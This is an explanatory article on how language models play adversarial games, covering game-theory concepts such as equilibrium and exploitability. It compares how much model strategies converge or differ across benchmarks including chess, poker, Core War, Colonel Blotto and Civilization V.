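# Strategic diversity among AI models in adversarial games

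## Games, strategies and how language models play them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now play games against one another in public contests. One of the largest is Game Arena, which Google DeepMind runs with the data-science platform Kaggle. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) observed in *Game Arena* that models playing ordinary chess there unanimously favoured a single opening, the Sicilian Defence. The Sicilian is one of 400 possible positions after each side has moved once, since each side has twenty legal first moves.

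Strategic diversity is how much strategies differ between models or between repeated runs of one model. The chess result suggests that there may be little of it, and raises three questions: whether models play alike in general, whether a model benefits from playing differently from the rest, and what playing differently shows about a model. Game theory provides the terms for the first two questions, and the answers to all three depend on how a language model arrives at a move.

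### The terms, in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. If the loser pays the winner a dollar and a tie costs nothing, whatever one player wins the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. If each player must also pay the house a dollar on a tie, the players still compete over who wins, but they share an interest in not choosing the same thing. This mix of conflict and common interest makes the game mixed-motive. Most contests between models are zero-sum. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classes seven of the ten games in Game Arena by November 2026 as zero-sum without qualification, including chess and two-player poker. Bargaining is a clear exception because both players gain from a deal and neither earns anything without one.

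A pure strategy always makes the same choice in the same situation, for example "always rock". A mixed strategy chooses among options at random with fixed probabilities. If an opponent plays rock with probability *r*, paper with probability *p* and scissors with probability *s*, a player earns on average *s* − *p* dollars per round from rock, *r* − *s* from paper and *p* − *r* from scissors. If the opponent plays rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, paper earns 25 cents a round, rock breaks even and scissors loses 25 cents. The best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent, is then to play paper every time.

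The same arithmetic applies to a group of opponents. The field is the set of opponents a player meets in a contest, together with the frequency of each strategy among them. If half the entrants always play rock, a quarter always paper and a quarter always scissors, a newcomer matched with a random entrant faces exactly the odds above, even though no entrant randomises. Rock is then the common play, or convention. Paper is an underused option, meaning a legal choice that the field makes less often than would be best against its own play.

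Scissors beats a player who always chooses paper, rock beats scissors, and paper beats rock, so the best responses form a cycle. The cycle stops only when both players choose each option a third of the time. Each option then has an expected payoff of zero. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Always playing rock also breaks even against an opponent who plays equal thirds, but that opponent may switch to paper.

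Exploitability measures that danger as the amount a strategy loses to its best response, compared with equilibrium play. "Always rock" has an exploitability of a dollar a round, the half-rock mixture has 25 cents, and equal thirds has zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, playing each option a third of the time is the equilibrium only because every win has the same payoff. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a variant in which rock beats scissors 4 to 0 but paper beats rock only 3 to 1. The equilibrium is then half paper and a quarter each of rock and scissors. Each player's mixture has to leave the other with no reason to prefer one option, and the extra paper offsets the appeal of rock's larger payoff. The variant is useful for testing because a player who picks uniformly at random no longer plays the equilibrium.

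### What equilibrium play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, provided the rules favour neither seat or the players take turns in each. This result goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, and it explains much of how researchers built strong game programs. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who created the poker program Pluribus, note that every earlier superhuman program for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than to find and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

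A player who keeps this guarantee earns less from weak opponents than it could. Against someone who always plays rock, choosing each move a third of the time earns nothing on average, while always playing paper would earn a dollar a round. Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because equilibrium play there doesn't profit from any mistake. In poker, a bad call loses money even to an opponent who isn't looking for bad calls, so equilibrium play does beat weak players, though by less than a best response would. A player could start from equilibrium and shift towards exploiting the weaknesses it observes. But as Brown and Sandholm point out, this shift makes the player exploitable too, since the opponent may also change, and the methods available in 2019 needed to observe too many hands to be practical outside small games.

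Some equilibria require no randomness. Both chess players see the whole board, so chess has some pure strategy with zero exploitability, although the game is far too large for anyone to have found it. Poker players can't see each other's cards, so a player who always bets strong hands and never bets weak ones reveals which kind they hold. Identical play in chess may therefore only mean that everybody has found a good move, whereas in poker a predictable choice can be a weakness in itself.

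The guarantee disappears with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space players evenly. If each player correctly works out one of these equilibria on their own and takes a place in it, the group will probably still end up unevenly spaced. Making the payoffs add up to zero does not restore the guarantee. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains that any two-player game that is not zero-sum can be turned into a three-player game that is, by adding a dummy player who makes no choices and absorbs the difference. Two-player mixed-motive games therefore have the same problem. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) adds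 that outside two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategy and the strategy with the best worst case can differ, so a cautious player no longer knows which to choose.

Strategies without a performance guarantee can still do well in practice. According to *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2020), following an equilibrium in a game with more than two players carries no such guarantee, yet an equilibrium strategy beat a variety of programs that students had written for a three-player form of poker. Pluribus, which also had no guarantee, beat elite professionals at six-player poker. How well a strategy does in such games depends on the opponents and has to be tested through play.

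### From text to move

A program called a harness describes the game to the language model in text, reads the reply and carries out the move. In Game Arena's chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give the model the current position in a standard one-line code, the moves so far and the colour it is playing, but not a list of legal moves. They tell it to play its strongest legal move, to reason step by step and to end with the move in chess notation. If the reply is illegal, the harness reports only that it was illegal and asks again. The model loses the game after a fourth failure.

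The poker harness includes more advice. The model sees a record of every earlier hand in a block of 100, including the cards the opponent held. It is told to maximise average winnings, use equilibrium play by default and depart from it when the opponent shows a tendency worth exploiting. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wanted to rule out other reasonable aims, such as protecting a bankroll, which is sensible for a ranking. But a model's apparent poker style therefore partly reflects these instructions, and a different prompt might bring out a different style.

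The model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Sampling temperature controls the draw. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning first gives one move a probability of 80 per cent and another 20 per cent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the split becomes about 94 to 6, at temperature 2 about 67 to 33, and at zero the likelier move comes up every time. Temperature can spread or concentrate a model's choices, but it does not change which one the model ranks first.

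Random sampling mostly does not make a language model play mixed strategies. When a model reasons first, the randomness affects the wording of its reasoning, which has usually settled the move before the model writes it down. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the version with equal prizes, the equilibrium is to choose each option half the time. Gemma 4, a Google model, reasoned at temperature 1 and picked whichever option the prompt listed first in all 1,440 runs. Foster also told the models what probabilities to use, and none followed them reliably without a tool that supplies random numbers. *Failure to Mix* (2025) similarly reports that models worked out the right mixture in their reasoning and then failed to carry it out.

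The probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which can include recorded chess games, opening manuals and poker hands. A move that often follows a given position in that text becomes a likely continuation. Game Arena offers indirect signs of this. The weaker chess models needed many retries for illegal moves, but only about 10 to 20 per cent of those retries came early in the game, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute partly to memorised openings. Early positions are also easier to keep track of, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers also chose the format of their poker records partly because it is probably common in training data.

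Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good answers. A model trained this way replies with a move when told to play its strongest one, while a purely pretrained model might continue the text as a chess columnist would. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This stage contributes a good deal to models' ability to reason at length before replying. The scored tasks may be unrelated to the game being played, so a model may play poker with habits that earned reward in mathematics or programming.

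Training gives the model a learned prior, meaning what it expects or prefers before it sees evidence from the current game. Playing a match does not retrain the model, so it can adapt to an opponent only by using the history in its prompt. When the harness clears that history, the adaptation is lost.

### Programs that learn by self-play

Earlier game programs, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, developed their strategies differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, without human games. It began with random moves and played against itself. For each position, its neural network produced a probability for every move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search used both to explore continuations and returned improved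 move probabilities, from which the program sampled its move. After each game, training shifted the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those of the search. After 700,000 training steps, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine.

Search accounts for much of the difference between specialized game programs and language models. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, while a language model in Game Arena has only its written reasoning. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes language models as relying on pattern recognition to narrow the options. They also handle chance differently. Pluribus, which like AlphaZero learned by self-play from a random start, computed explicit probabilities for its actions and could sample from them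 directly, whereas a language model has to turn probabilities described in words into a random choice.

AlphaZero learned chess without human teachers, yet it discovered all twelve of the most common human openings and played each of them frequently during training. Agreement on an opening is therefore weak evidence of copying, because learners can find the same good moves independently. When a language model plays the Sicilian Defence, it may be copying text it was trained on or choosing the opening for its strength, and these two explanations are hard to distinguish.

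However, self-play does not always produce the same strategy. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) compares four training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Against the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening for White, two runs put about 90 per cent of their preference on a knight move known as the Berlin Defence. The other two put nearly as much on a pawn move that got almost none from the first two. The two replies are about equal in chess theory. When options are that close, chance early in training can be enough to give two copies of a program different conventions, even if they have the same design, objective and attitude to risk.

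## What it means for models to play alike

Equally trained copies of AlphaZero preferred two different replies to the Ruy Lopez, so strong players don't always choose the same move. Players can also agree on a move when they are weak. A report that models "converge" may mean any of four things.

"Playing alike" can mean four things. One model may make the same choice each time it meets the same situation. Different models may choose the same moves. Different methods may earn the same results against the same opponents, whatever moves they use. Or all the players may be approaching best play, which in a two-player zero-sum game means that their exploitability is falling towards zero.

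If every player in a rock-paper-scissors field always plays rock, they all repeat themselves, make the same move and get the same results: a tie with rock, a loss to paper and a win over scissors. Yet "always rock" is as exploitable as a strategy in this game can be. Players who choose each option at random a third of the time, whether with dice or a random-number program, can't be exploited, but any two of them make the same choice in only a third of rounds. Repetition, shared moves and shared results are therefore compatible with both the worst play and the best. Only movement towards best play is evidence of skill, and measuring it requires an outside standard, such as exploitability or a solver's list of correct moves.

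### Agreement and repetition

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines the agreement rate as how often two independent agents give the same answer. Suppose White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares. Model A replies with the Sicilian Defence in 80 per cent of games and with its own king's pawn in the other 20 per cent, while model B splits its games evenly between the two replies. A and B agree in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 50 per cent of games. Two copies of A agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent.

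Ballestero and colleagues report agreement between copies of a model separately from agreement between different models, because either can be high without the other. If one model always plays the Sicilian and another always plays the French Defence, each always agrees with its own copies but never with the other model, so the group is diverse even though each model always plays the same way. The researchers also distinguish similarity that exists when models have no reason to match from similarity that appears or disappears when matching is rewarded or penalised. A raw agreement rate means little without knowing how many sensible options there were, because two players choosing at random agree half the time when there are two moves and a twentieth of the time when there are twenty.

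Action entropy measures how widely one player spreads its choices in a given position. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, estimate it by asking a model for a move eight times in the same position. A move that comes up with frequency *p* adds −*p* log₂ *p* bits to the total. Eight identical answers give zero, a split of six and two gives 0.81 bits, an even split between two moves gives 1 bit, and eight different moves give 3 bits, the maximum for eight samples. Entropy doesn't depend on which moves a player chooses, so a model that always plays the Sicilian and one that always plays the French both score zero.

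A player might repeat itself because it has found the only good move. Sha and colleagues could check this because they used tic-tac-toe and three variants of it, games small enough for a program to find strong or provably best moves. They calculated the highest entropy that a player could have at a given level of accuracy. If a position has *n* legal moves, *k* of them optimal, and the player picks an optimal one with probability *p*, entropy is highest when the player spreads its choices evenly within each group. The ceiling is then

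*h*(*p*) + *p* log₂ *k* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (*n* − *k*),

where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. With six legal moves, two of them optimal, a perfect player can still have an entropy of 1 bit by alternating between the two. A player who is right half the time can have 2.5 bits. A player who has one fixed move for every such position, and happens to be right in half of them, has zero, and its accuracy does not explain why.

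Sha and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and two fine-tuned versions of it, each with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning reduced entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was already choosing the same move almost every time. Reasoning improved accuracy substantially only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Fine-tuning also narrowed the choices, and entropy mostly fell further below the ceiling than the gain in accuracy required. In matches against fixed opponents, many versions played weakly and with very little variety. The experiments cover small games and mostly one family of models, but they are enough to show that consistent play does not imply competent play.

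### Results profiles

A results profile is the list of a player's scores against a fixed set of opponents. If the opponents are "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors", in that order, then "always rock" has the profile (0, −1, 1), "always paper" has (1, 0, −1), and a player who mixes in equal thirds has (0, 0, 0). The distance between two profiles is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. It is √6, or about 2.4, between "always rock" and "always paper", and √2, or about 1.4, between "always rock" and equal thirds. Two equal-thirds players are at distance zero, although they make the same choice in only a third of rounds.

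Whether two players look alike depends on the opponents they face. In rock-paper-scissors, if the only opponent always plays rock, then a player who always plays rock and one who picks each move at random a third of the time both average zero, so the most exploitable player has the same profile as the least exploitable one.

*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes behavioural diversity, which is difference in what players do, from response diversity, which is difference in their results. Liu, Jia and colleagues want one measure to cover both, partly because a slight difference in behaviour can change the reward enormously. For example, two chess players may agree on 39 moves out of 40, but one may lose because the move they differ on allows checkmate.

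*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) proposes a measure called effective diversity, which, unlike the two kinds of diversity above, takes account of quality. It treats the choice of which entrant to send into a match as a game, finds the equilibrium of that game, and counts only the entrants that the equilibrium uses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses each of the three pure strategies one third of the time. There are three winning pairings, each worth 1 and each occurring with probability one ninth, so effective diversity is one third. If a new entrant beats all the others, the equilibrium always sends that entrant, and effective diversity falls to zero. In Game Arena's poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 won most of its matches against each of its nine opponents. Measured by match wins, that field therefore has no effective diversity,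 however much the models' styles differ.

### The Sicilian Defence

The models in Game Arena all prefer the Sicilian, which is a case of shared moves. The opening depends on two decisions, since White has to advance the king's pawn and Black has to answer with the pawn in front of the queen's bishop. A model can favour an opening without playing it every time, so the shared preference does not show how consistently any one model repeats itself. The models may also play alike well past the first move. The sample game that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print to illustrate their prompt follows a well-known line of the Najdorf Variation, a branch of the Sicilian, for nine moves on each side, though one game cannot show how common that is.

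The models' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, ranged from 1325 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview to zero for DeepSeek V3.2, the lowest-rated model, which anchored the scale. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means that the stronger player can expect to score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the Stockfish chess engine to estimate each side's winning chances and found that the models were roughly level through the opening and separated in the middlegame. The best and worst models favoured the same defence, so favouring it is not evidence of skill.

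Concerned about this habit, the researchers added a second version of the contest, Chess Opening, to reduce reliance on a narrow repertoire and test whether models could adapt early in the game. Each game starts after one move by each side, from one of twenty positions chosen for their popularity on the chess website Lichess. The other rules are the same.

The rankings barely changed. Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven models, 54 kept the same order. Only the top two switched places: Gemini 3 Flash Preview had trailed Gemini 3 Pro Preview 1297 to 1325, but then led 1263 to 1253. Both gaps are much smaller than the margins of error, around 100 points either way. No model's rating changed by more than 75 points.

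Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that the original ranking did not depend entirely on models repeating favourable, familiar openings, and the evidence supports this. A habit shared by both players gives neither an obvious advantage, so it would have been surprising if it had decided who won.

The preset openings do not test whether one model could gain by abandoning the Sicilian while the rest kept it, because they changed every model's play at once. They were also popular openings, which the models had probably met in their training text, and after the first two moves each model was free to steer towards positions it preferred. The ratings, with a margin of error of 100 points, are also too imprecise to detect a small benefit. An advantage of 20 Elo points, for example, would raise a player's expected score against an equal opponent only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

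### Different code, similar results

Game Arena's chess players shared moves but differed in results. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse in Core War, a 1984 game in which players write short programs in simple machine instructions. A simulator loads the programs at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 cells and runs one instruction from each in turn. The last program running wins, so each is written to crash the others. Instructions and data share memory, so a program can scatter fatal instructions for its opponent to run into, copy itself to many places, or search for the opponent before attacking.

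In this study the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and revised the programs but did not play. In each round it produced variations on existing programs, and the simulator scored them in battle. The search kept the best program of each type, with types defined by how much memory a program touched and how many parallel processes it started. The round's winner then joined the list of opponents for the next round. In the full version of the method, every new program fought all the earlier winners as well as the program that began the run.

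Kumar and colleagues first tried a single round against a fixed target. For each of 294 human-written programs, they evolved a specialist to beat it. For 96.3 per cent of the human-written programs, at least one specialist won or tied, but the average specialist beat or tied only 27.9 per cent of them. Achieving the higher figure requires knowing which specialist to send against each opponent, so a contestant who has to enter one program before seeing the opposition can expect only the lower one.

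They then did 96 independent runs of many rounds, starting each run from a different human program. They tested each winner against 317 human programs, recorded the outcomes as its results profile, and measured its generality as the share of those opponents it beat or tied. To compare the code, they used a text embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists.

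Average generality rose over the rounds. The results profiles from different runs grew more alike, while the variation in the code stayed about the same. Kumar and colleagues compare this with convergent evolution in biology, in which mammals and insects evolved eyes independently and by different genetic routes. Within each run, the profile also changed less and less from round to round. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this, since adding one opponent to a long list makes little difference. But this does not explain the convergence between runs, because each run built up its own list of opponents.

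The effect was weak. It did not appear in every run, and it became visible only when the researchers combined many runs. If their fitted curve continued to hold, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Some of the similarity also comes from how battles are scored. A program scores more the longer it survives and the sooner its opponent crashes, up to a limit. Programs that quickly crash nearly every opponent all score close to that limit, so profiles can become more similar simply because all the programs are improving. Programs that crash almost at once against everyone would also have similar profiles, with scores near zero. The evidence of skill is the rise in generality, which the researchers measured separately from the convergence.

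Another possibility is that the runs converged because the same language model, with the same instructions, wrote all the programs. The lasting variety in the code counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the model keeps writing the same program. But an embedding of source code is a crude guide to how a program works, since programs that do the same thing can have different names and comments. The embedding does carry some information about function, since a linear model using only the embedding accounted for about 44 per cent of the variation in generality among programs it was not trained on.

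The programs also could not all be ranked in a single order of strength, even as they improved. Kumar and colleagues found sets of three in which each program beat one of the others and lost to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. Such cycles were 77 per cent rarer when new programs trained against a long history of earlier winners than when they trained only against the latest one. A program that has to beat only the latest winner can do so with a tactic that would have lost to an earlier one.

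### Strong players that look alike

*Pick Your Battles* (2021) argues for coupling diversity with effectiveness on the grounds that there are typically far more ways to act incompetently than effectively. If so, strong players should resemble one another more than weak players do.

*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind from a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, where 76 teams entered 944 agents in four games. In one of the games, Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among three battlefields. The larger force wins each battlefield, and whoever takes more battlefields wins the round. To compare entrants in the division restricted to small open models (up to about nine billion parameters), the researchers computed an embedding of every reply, averaged these for each entrant, and measured how close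 the averages were.

The top three Blotto entrants, with skill ratings of 36.8, 31.8 and 29.8 on a scale where newcomers start at 25, formed a tight cluster. Two lower-ranked entrants, rated 17.4 and 5.5, were far from it. Wang and colleagues suggest that winning strategies fall within a fairly narrow range of possible behaviour.

A shared base model does not explain the cluster. Two of the top three teams built on Qwen3-8B and the third on Meta's Llama 3.1. The entrant rated 5.5 also used Qwen3-8B. The top three teams also used different methods. One trained its model by reinforcement learning, one had its model write and run code during the game without retraining it, and one fine-tuned on recorded games.

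The format of the answers is a more serious problem. A legal Blotto reply must give a letter and a number for each battlefield, so any two legal replies look much alike as text. Suppose each player has 20 troops. The replies "A7 B7 C6", "A12 B4 C4" and "A10 B10 C0" differ only in their digits, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors. An embedding may still put all three close together. Averaging an entrant's replies removes even more of its strategy, including how it changed its allocation after a loss.

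The same problem may account for part of the scatter among weak entrants. Errors, mostly badly formed replies, affected 8.5 per cent of Blotto games in the final stage, but the top three entrants caused none in 446 games. If a weaker entrant broke the template or surrounded its answer with extra text, its average would move away from the cluster whatever its troop allocations were. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that format strongly affects surface similarity. Their Codenames results are a useful check, because a clue in that game is just one word and a number. Similarity there was high across all entrants, strong and weak. Comparing the Blotto allocations as numbers, or the entrants' results against a common list of opponents, would better test whether the strong players had found similar strategies.

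The best entrants looked less alike where players could write freely. In Secret Mafia, a game of hidden roles in which six players argue over whom to eliminate, the top four entrants split into two clusters. The second-ranked entrant, rated 23.8, wrote very differently from the other three, rated 27.2, 18.4 and 12.5. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that several styles can succeed. But the ratings are a poor guide to skill here, because about half the games contained an error and entrants could rise by outlasting opponents who made invalid moves. Two entrants with different styles may therefore have earned similar ratings mainly because both followed the rules.

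## How alike current models play, and where they differ

Studies of many models and games reach different conclusions about how alike the models are. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 standard games and concluded that they have similar competitive skill but differ greatly in how readily they cooperate. Studies of poker, the strategy game Civilization V and the prisoner's dilemma report that each model has its own style.

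These findings conflict less than they seem to. In two-player zero-sum games, strong models earn similar results and tend to choose the same moves. Distinct styles appear mainly in games that reward cooperation and in contests with many players, where very different approaches can do about equally well. How similar the models look also depends on whether researchers compare average scores, single moves or habits over a whole game.

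### Similar scores in competitive games

Affonso tested 25 models from seven companies. Six were Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6), eight came from OpenAI (GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.4) and six from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro). The other five were DeepSeek V3 and R1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral's Ministral 14B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash. Together they made 826,990 decisions in games of five to twenty rounds. Each prompt gave the rules, the payoffs and the history of play, and labelled the moves with neutral letters instead of names such as "cooperate".

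Affonso measured how alike the models were using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of their scores divided by the average. It was 0.06 for coordination, the share of rounds in which both players chose the same option, and 0.11 for strategic depth. One test of strategic depth is the beauty contest, in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 should name 33, one who expects an average of 33 should name 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero. Cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

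Models differ much more in cooperation than in coordination or strategic depth. The coefficient of variation for the 25 cooperation rates works out at about 0.5, roughly eight times the figure for coordination and five times the figure for strategic depth. These coefficients can't be compared with ratios of highest to lowest. The highest cooperation rate was 48 times the lowest, while the highest coordination score was about 1.4 times the lowest. The 48-fold difference is so large mainly because one model, GPT-5 Nano, almost never cooperated. If it had cooperated 3 per cent of the time, the difference would have been 24-fold.

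A low coefficient of variation also does not show that models make the same moves. The coordination score averages six games, including the stag hunt, in which two players earn most by hunting a stag together but either can settle for a hare alone. A pair that always hunts stag and a pair that always hunts hare both coordinate perfectly, though they have no moves in common. The six also include matching pennies, a zero-sum game. Against an opponent who picks each side half the time, a player who always picks heads and a player who tosses a coin both match in half the rounds on average.

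Affonso also compared the models' moves more directly, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two models' choice frequencies match and grows as they diverge. Models were further apart in cooperative games than in competitive ones such as auctions, which supports the general finding. But the measure doesn't capture the order of moves, so a model that cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five is at distance zero from one that alternates for ten rounds.

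Only a few of the 38 games are zero-sum, including matching pennies and Colonel Blotto, a troop-allocation game. Auctions are competitive but not zero-sum, because bidders as a group gain when they all bid low. Affonso's claim that models would be interchangeable in zero-sum contests therefore rests on a small part of the data.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) compares the two types of game more cleanly. It matched ten open models against one another: three sizes of IBM's Granite 4.1, three Mistral models (Ministral 3 3B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Mistral-Small 3.2), Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B, and two sizes of Qwen3.5. In Colonel Blotto, every model averaged between 48.5 and 50.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. In Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and both lose profit if their combined output is too high, averages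 ranged from 7.8 to 48.9.

Mammadli and colleagues point out that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same expected payoff, so models that play close to equilibrium can't outscore one another. But models that all used the same poor troop allocation would also tie at 50, so researchers have to look at the models' moves to tell the two cases apart.

### Shared moves in new card games

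*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) uses card games that no model could have memorised. Its program generates two-player zero-sum betting games from a stock of parts. One game uses eight cards and lets players peek at some of each other's cards between rounds of betting. A hand's score is the sum of its ranks, with a bonus for a pair of jacks and a penalty for each king.

Twelve models played 50 such games in more than 40,000 matches. Nine played in April and May 2026. Four of these were Google models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the open Gemma 4 31B), and the others were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.5, DeepSeek V3.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, joined in September.

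In these zero-sum matches, two or more models answered exactly the same prompt 25,489 times. After a correction for chance, models of similar strength agreed more often than other pairs, but models from the same company agreed no more often than models from different companies. For cooperation, Affonso reports nearly the opposite, that a model's company is the best predictor of its behavior.

The strong models agree largely because they have found good moves. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games, 26 exactly and one almost exactly, and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. In 99.1 per cent of its decisions in solved games, GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal move against equilibrium play. When it and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different moves, both were optimal 83 per cent of the time, so many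 of the remaining differences between strong models are choices between equally good moves.

Agreement fell in the harder games, even among the strong models. Most of those games are too large to solve, so nobody can tell how many of the disagreements in them are harmless.

A model can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one, just as a player who always chooses rock breaks even against someone who plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability. Shadarevian and colleagues gave models the same prompt ten times at points where equilibrium play is random. GPT-6 Astra gave more than one answer at only 9 per cent of these points. An opponent who knew how Astra played these games could have won about 0.02 chips a deal from it, and about 0.06 from the top models on average. The best models agree with one another and also repeat themselves, but opponents can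 exploit the repetition much less in these games than in rock-paper-scissors.

Equally strong models gained their advantage in different games. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same average advantage over the field, at 0.64 and 0.63 chips a game. But GPT-5.4 benefited more in games where the best choice depended more on what happened later in the deal. For each standard deviation increase in this dependence, its advantage grew by 0.37 chips, compared with 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma 4 31B, a weaker model, gained most in games where a player's own hidden cards mattered more.

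Such profiles are weak evidence of distinct styles, because they record where a model earns more, which may depend on where its rivals make mistakes. Only 11 of the 60 trends that Shadarevian and colleagues estimated were statistically significant. Strong models pulled further ahead in games where later events matter, and this single pattern accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in results across games. After removing it, the researchers found no significant correlation between any two models, though with 50 games they could have missed a weaker one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do better in the same kind of game and differ mainly in how much better they do.

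### Different styles at larger tables

Differences in style are easier to see in poker with more than two players. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven models at one table for no-limit Texas Hold'em: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2. They played 1,000 hands in 50 sessions of 20, and each model started every session with $1,000 in chips.

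Poker players often describe style with two numbers. The first is the share of hands in which a player chooses to put money in the pot, which ranged from 14.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 32.0 per cent for GPT-5.4. The second is the number of bets and raises per call, a measure of aggression, which was 0.69 for Kimi K2 and 3.34 for Grok 4. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to which cards the models were dealt.

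These styles had no simple relationship to winnings. GPT-5.4 entered more than twice as many pots as Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet they lost similar amounts, about $21 and $42 a session. Over the 50 sessions, Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730, Grok 4 won $3,705, and Kimi K2 lost $12,558. Singla and colleagues note that Claude was the only model above the median on both measures of style. With seven players, though, at least one is likely to have an unusual combination, and whatever combination the winner has will look like the reason it won.

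Each model was also scored on nine skills, including bet sizing, bluffing and reading opponents. Grok 4 had the highest average score but finished second in chips, while Claude finished first in chips despite ranking fifth on skills. The rank correlation between skills and chips was 0.57, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Results also varied widely between sessions. Given that variation, Claude's gain and Kimi's loss are too large to put down to luck, but Grok's gain is only slightly more than one standard error above zero. The experiment clearly shows that the models' styles differ, but it is too small to rule out a link between style and success. The most passive model did finish last.

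Chips only move between players at this table, so the game is zero-sum, like the generated card games. But with seven players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against a loss, and the value of a bet depends on how six others play. The measurements also differ, since Shadarevian and colleagues compared answers to identical prompts, while Singla and colleagues tallied each model's habits over hands in which the models held different cards. Two models could agree on most decisions and still have different totals if they consistently disagreed about borderline hands.

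Civilization V allows larger differences in approach, because a player can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 307 eight-player games in which a language model chose the overall strategy and the game's built-in AI moved the units. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and five from Chinese companies: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5.

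Chen and colleagues report how long each model pursued each route. Sonnet 4.5 spent 65.0 per cent of its time on science when it read the ordinary report on the state of the game, and 77.6 per cent when GPT-OSS-120B summarised much of that report for it. GPT-OSS-120B spent 51.7 per cent of its own time on diplomacy. MiniMax M2.5 spent 36 to 42 per cent of its time on culture and about 33 per cent on conquest.

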